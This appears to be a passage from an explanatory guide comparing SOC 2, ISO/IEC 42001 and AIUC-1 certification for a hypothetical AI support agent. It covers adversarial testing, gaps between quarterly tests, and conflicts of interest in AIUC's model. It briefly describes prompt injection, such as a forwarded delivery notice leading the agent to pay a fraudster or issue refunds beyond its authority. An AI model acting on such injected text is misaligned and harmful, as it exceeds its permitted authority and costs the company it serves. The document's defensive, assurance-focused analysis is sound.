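Suppose the invented mail-order company sends the university three documents with its answers: a SOC 2 report, an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate and an AIUC-1 certificate for the support agent. Only the AIUC-1 certificate involves testing the agent by attacking it.

### Three kinds of claim

**SOC 2** is a report on a company's general controls, such as who can log in to its systems. Licensed accountants write it using criteria from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. Fini, a supplier of AI support agents, says a Type II report covers whether security controls worked over six to twelve months. Such a report could give the university good evidence that former employees can't open the order database, but it wouldn't show whether a forwarded delivery notice can get the agent to pay a fraudster.

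In October, Umesh reported in *AICPA seeks feedback on proposed SOC 2 criteria update* (2026) that the AICPA had opened a consultation on changing the SOC 2 criteria. Comments close on January 15, 2027, according to CPA Practice Advisor's *AICPA Proposes Update of SOC 2 Trust Services Criteria* (2026). The accounting firm KPMG expects the new criteria to cover emerging technologies such as AI.

An **ISO/IEC 42001** certificate covers how a company manages AI: who is responsible, how it assesses risks and how it oversees a system from design to retirement. A company could earn the certificate even if attackers often fool its AI agent, provided the company has a sound process for finding and handling such problems. The certificate lasts three years, with a surveillance audit in each of the first two, according to the training site StartISO's *Maintaining Compliance*. The certifying bodies have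 their own standard, whose subjects include impartiality and conflicts of interest, according to iTeh's *ISO/IEC 42006:2025*.

**AIUC-1** certifies a particular AI agent, using a mixture of audits and attacks.

| | SOC 2 Type II | ISO/IEC 42001 | AIUC-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | A company's general controls | A company's management of AI | One AI agent and the controls around it |
| Period | A past window of 6 to 12 months | 3 years, with surveillance audits | 12 months, with tests at least every 3 months |
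| Who stands behind it | The AICPA | Certification bodies, which outside bodies accredit | The company that wrote it |
| Evidence about prompt injection | Usually none | Whether the company has a process for it | Results of attacks on the agent |

### How AIUC-1 works

The startup Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) wrote the standard, which bears its name. AIUC launched publicly in July 2025 with $15 million from investors and a plan to combine insurance, audits and certification (Fortune, 2025). The Cloud Security Alliance (2026) lists technical contributors to the standard from Stanford, MIT, Google Cloud and several other organisations, including the Alliance itself.

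AIUC described its certification process in *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, a July 2026 response to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system. Outside auditors assess the supplier's controls, and AIUC tests the agent and issues the certificate after reviewing the results. One of the auditors, BSI, audits only the operational controls, according to *AIUC Agentic AI Certification*. CompliancePoint's *What is AIUC-1* estimates that preparation takes 5 to 10 weeks for a company that already has AI governance in place.

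The release of July 15, 2026 has 51 active requirements in six areas: data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability, and harm to society. AIUC illustrates them with an agent that attempts an unauthorised refund. The supplier has to show that the agent can use only approved tools, that its payments have limits, and that it keeps records of its tool calls. An outside tester then tries to get the agent to exceed its authority. The support agent's €100 limit and the employee's confirmation of larger refunds would both count as evidence, though AIUC treats human approval as optional.

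Five requirements call for outside testing at least quarterly for harmful replies, replies outside the agent's job, product-specific risks, made-up facts and misuse of tools. The requirement on jailbreaks and prompt injections sets no interval, but the guidance beneath it recommends testing at least quarterly. The certificate is valid for twelve months, and CompliancePoint says the supplier needs the quarterly tests to keep it valid.

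AIUC also updates the standard quarterly, according to *AIUC-1 Certification* by Fin, a company that sells a customer-service agent. In an early 2026 update, AIUC merged the requirement to document approvals of system changes into the accountability requirement. Two suppliers with valid certificates may therefore have met different versions of the standard.

The requirements set no maximum attack success rate (ASR). A supplier that skips its tests puts its certificate at risk, but the requirements don't specify what happens to the certificate if a retest goes badly. Under the guidance, suppliers should record the results, assign somebody to fix the problem and track the repair. A buyer should find out in writing how a bad result would affect the certificate before relying on it.

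A certificate also can't show how an agent did when somebody first attacked it. Sensiba, another accredited auditor, says that vulnerabilities found in testing are fixed before AIUC issues the certificate. Those repairs are the most useful part of the process.

The number of tests isn't very informative by itself either. In August, KPMG (2026) announced a certificate for one product, aIQ Capture, after more than 900 technical tests on several subjects, including made-up facts, content safety and prompt injection. If, hypothetically, 180 of 900 tests were prompt injections and every attack failed, the true success rate of such attacks could still be as high as 1.7%, even if the attempts were independent.

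### How long a regression could go unseen

Suppose the outside tests are 13 weeks apart and the company updates its agent every week, starting just after a test. A fault in the first update would be in use for 13 weeks before the next test, a fault in the second for 12, and a fault in the last for one, an average of 7 weeks. The outside tester would test only one version in 13. If the company introduced a fault in week 2 and happened to remove it in week 9, no outside test would find it.

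That calculation assumes that the next test catches the fault. If each test has a 50% chance of catching it, the average rises to 20 weeks, because the tests miss the fault once on average and each miss adds 13 weeks. The October version of the support agent let 17 more attacks succeed per 1,200 attempts than the September version. With 500 real attacks a month at those rates, it would let through about 7 extra attacks a month, or 11 in 7 weeks and 33 in 20. The company found the problem in its own monthly run two weeks after the update.

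The interval could be even longer under a loose reading of the text. The requirements specify tests "at least every 3 months", but the guidance has "at least every quarter". A supplier could test on January 1 and June 30, almost six months apart, and still have tested in both quarters.

Between outside tests, AIUC-1 requires suppliers to decide which changes need formal approval and to test those changes before release. The guidance's examples include a new model, a material change to the system prompt, and a change of 10% in test performance. The October update would have needed approval on the first two grounds but not the third, because the share of attacks that the agent resisted fell only from 98.8% to 97.4%. However, the supplier runs these tests itself, and that version would have passed the company's nightly set of 60 attacks.

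Testing after each important change would close more of the gap than testing on a fixed schedule. AIUC recommends this to financial institutions and lists many changes that should prompt a reassessment, such as new tools, new permissions and changes in the threats.

### Zeltser's criticisms

In *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, the security executive Lenny Zeltser raises three objections to the way AIUC-1 is set up. The first is that the supplier decides which agent to certify, and with which tools and data, because the standard doesn't define "AI agent". The mail-order company could certify a version that answers questions about deliveries, then sell the version that issues refunds. An accurate certificate would name the first version, but a customer who saw only the logo on a website would probably assume that both were certified.

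Zeltser's second objection is that the supplier chooses and pays the auditor. Auditors want repeat business, and he thinks promises of "fast and easy" reports have already damaged the credibility of SOC reports. More auditors are entering the market, including Sensiba (2026), which announced its full accreditation in November. That gives suppliers more opportunity to choose a lenient one. The problem is smaller for the attacks on the agent, because AIUC runs those itself whichever auditor the supplier picks.

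The third objection, which Zeltser considers the most important, is that AIUC writes the standard, accredits the auditors, runs the tests, issues the certificates and sells insurance for the agents it certifies. Zeltser compares this to credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when companies paid the agencies that rated them and the ratings became inflated. AIUC seems to view the resemblance more favourably. TBPN Digest's *AIUC launches the world's first AI insurance policy with ElevenLabs* (2026), a summary of an interview with AIUC's chief executive, Rune Kvist, describes the standard as modelled on SOC 2 and on the ratings of Moody's, one of those agencies.

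According to Schellman, the first accredited auditor, AIUC's team also helps the supplier fix gaps in its policies and technical controls before AIUC tests the agent, a role Zeltser doesn't mention. So AIUC partly tests its own advice. International rules forbid bodies that certify management systems, such as those under ISO/IEC 42001, from consulting on the systems they certify. Schellman itself acts only as an assessor.

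Since June 2026, suppliers in the Cloud Security Alliance's public registry have been able to display AIUC-1 certificates there. In October, the AICPA joined AIUC in offering a combined review (Bramwell, 2026, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*), which The Professions Cloud's *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)* (2026) describes as SOC 2 and AIUC-1 together. The involvement of these two organisations makes the standard look less like one startup's private project. But both now have a stake in its success, so neither is the neutral supervisor that Zeltser finds missing.

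### Would insurance losses keep AIUC honest?

According to Zeltser, AIUC's founders reply that insurance gives them a reason to be strict. If AIUC certifies a weak agent and the agent causes a loss, AIUC loses money. That would be a real difference from credit rating agencies, which didn't have to pay when the bonds they had rated failed.

The reply works only if AIUC bears a good part of the loss. AIUC arranged its first policy in February 2026, for the voice-AI company ElevenLabs. TBPN Digest reports that traditional insurers backed the policy, so they would presumably bear some of any loss. *AIUC $40m* (Neely, 2026) reports that the company has raised $40 million and describes its premise that a $20 coding agent can cause $200 million of damage. AIUC couldn't pay for a loss of that size by itself.

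An invented example shows how much AIUC's share of the losses matters. Suppose AIUC earns €50,000 from a certificate, the agent's policy pays up to €1 million, and lax testing raises the chance of a full claim by 2 percentage points. Lax testing then adds €20,000 in expected claims. If AIUC bears the whole loss, it still comes out €30,000 ahead by issuing the certificate. If it bears a tenth, its expected loss is only €2,000. The certificate would become unprofitable only if lax testing raised the chance of a full claim by more than 5 percentage points when AIUC bears the whole loss, or more than 50 when it bears a tenth.

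This leaves out AIUC's reputation and its relationship with the insurers. A few large claims could lead the insurers to withdraw their backing, which would hurt AIUC far more than its share of the payments. The insurers also have their own money at risk, so they have good reason to check AIUC's tests. So the incentive is real, but it works mostly through the insurers and is less direct than the founders suggest.

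It also covers only insured harm. The ElevenLabs policy covers data leaks and financial losses from made-up facts. If the support agent's policy covered the same two things, a leaked address list might lead to a claim, but a €40 refund to a fraudster probably wouldn't. A supplier that holds a certificate without buying insurance pays AIUC a fee but exposes it to no losses.

AIUC disclosed its commercial interest to the Financial Stability Board and warned that relying on a few assurance providers or testing methods can create false confidence in many places at once. It also wrote that certificates should never replace a buyer's own judgement.

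### What to ask a certificate holder

Zeltser still thinks an AIUC-1 report is useful evidence that somebody tested controls specific to agents. That seems right, especially for a small buyer that can't attack the agent itself. The following questions, some of them his, would tell the university how much the certificate is worth:

| Question | Reason for asking |
|---|---|
| Which agent, model version, tools and data did the audit cover? | The product on sale may have tools that nobody tested |
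| Which release of AIUC-1 did you meet? | The requirements change during the year |
| What did the latest technical test find, and what have you changed since? | The annual audit may describe a much older agent |
| How many injections succeeded before you made repairs, and how many afterwards? | A certificate shows neither number |
| Which safety requirements did you meet with documents alone? | Zeltser warns that some of them allow this |
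| Will you tell us if a retest goes badly? | The certificate may stay valid |
| Who insures the agent, who bears the losses, and what does the policy exclude? | The founders' argument depends on the answers |

Zeltser also advises buyers to check for ISO/IEC 42001, which covers the management around the agent, since AIUC-1 covers the agent itself. If the supplier's answers are good, the university may need fewer tests of its own, but it would still want the monthly results because they are more recent.

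### Laws that require monitoring

Certificates are voluntary, but some monitoring is a legal duty. Article 72 of the EU AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk AI system to collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime. The provider must follow a written plan and use the data to check that the system still meets the Act's requirements.

High-risk uses include screening job applicants, scoring people's credit and deciding who gets into a university. Handling refunds for broken lamps isn't on the list, so Article 72 wouldn't apply to the support agent. It could apply if a university later used the same agent to assess applications.

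Amendments that the EU agreed in 2026, known as the Digital Omnibus, postponed the high-risk rules from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027 for the listed uses, and from August 2, 2027 to August 2, 2028 for AI in products with their own safety laws, such as lifts. Article 72 covers only high-risk systems, so it has little practical effect before then. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models, possibly including the company's model provider, have had a separate duty to carry out adversarial tests since August 2025.

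The EU's older General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) matters more for the support agent. It requires companies that handle personal data to have suitable security and, where appropriate, a process for testing it regularly. An agent that can look up customers' addresses is an obvious candidate for such tests. If an attacker obtains the addresses, the company normally has 72 hours after learning of the breach to notify the authorities.

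The main US federal purchasing rules for AI come from two memoranda that the White House budget office issued in April 2025. M-25-21 requires agencies to monitor "high-impact" AI, which includes systems whose output is a main basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. M-25-22, on buying AI, directs agencies to write contracts that allow continued testing and monitoring. It applies to purchases put out to tender from October 1, 2025. These rules bind federal agencies, so they affect suppliers only through government contracts.

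None of these laws and rules sets a maximum attack success rate (ASR), so a supplier that advertises a 1.2% ASR as "within the legal limit" is making a false claim. The AI Act requires high-risk systems to have an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and the GDPR requires security appropriate to the risk.
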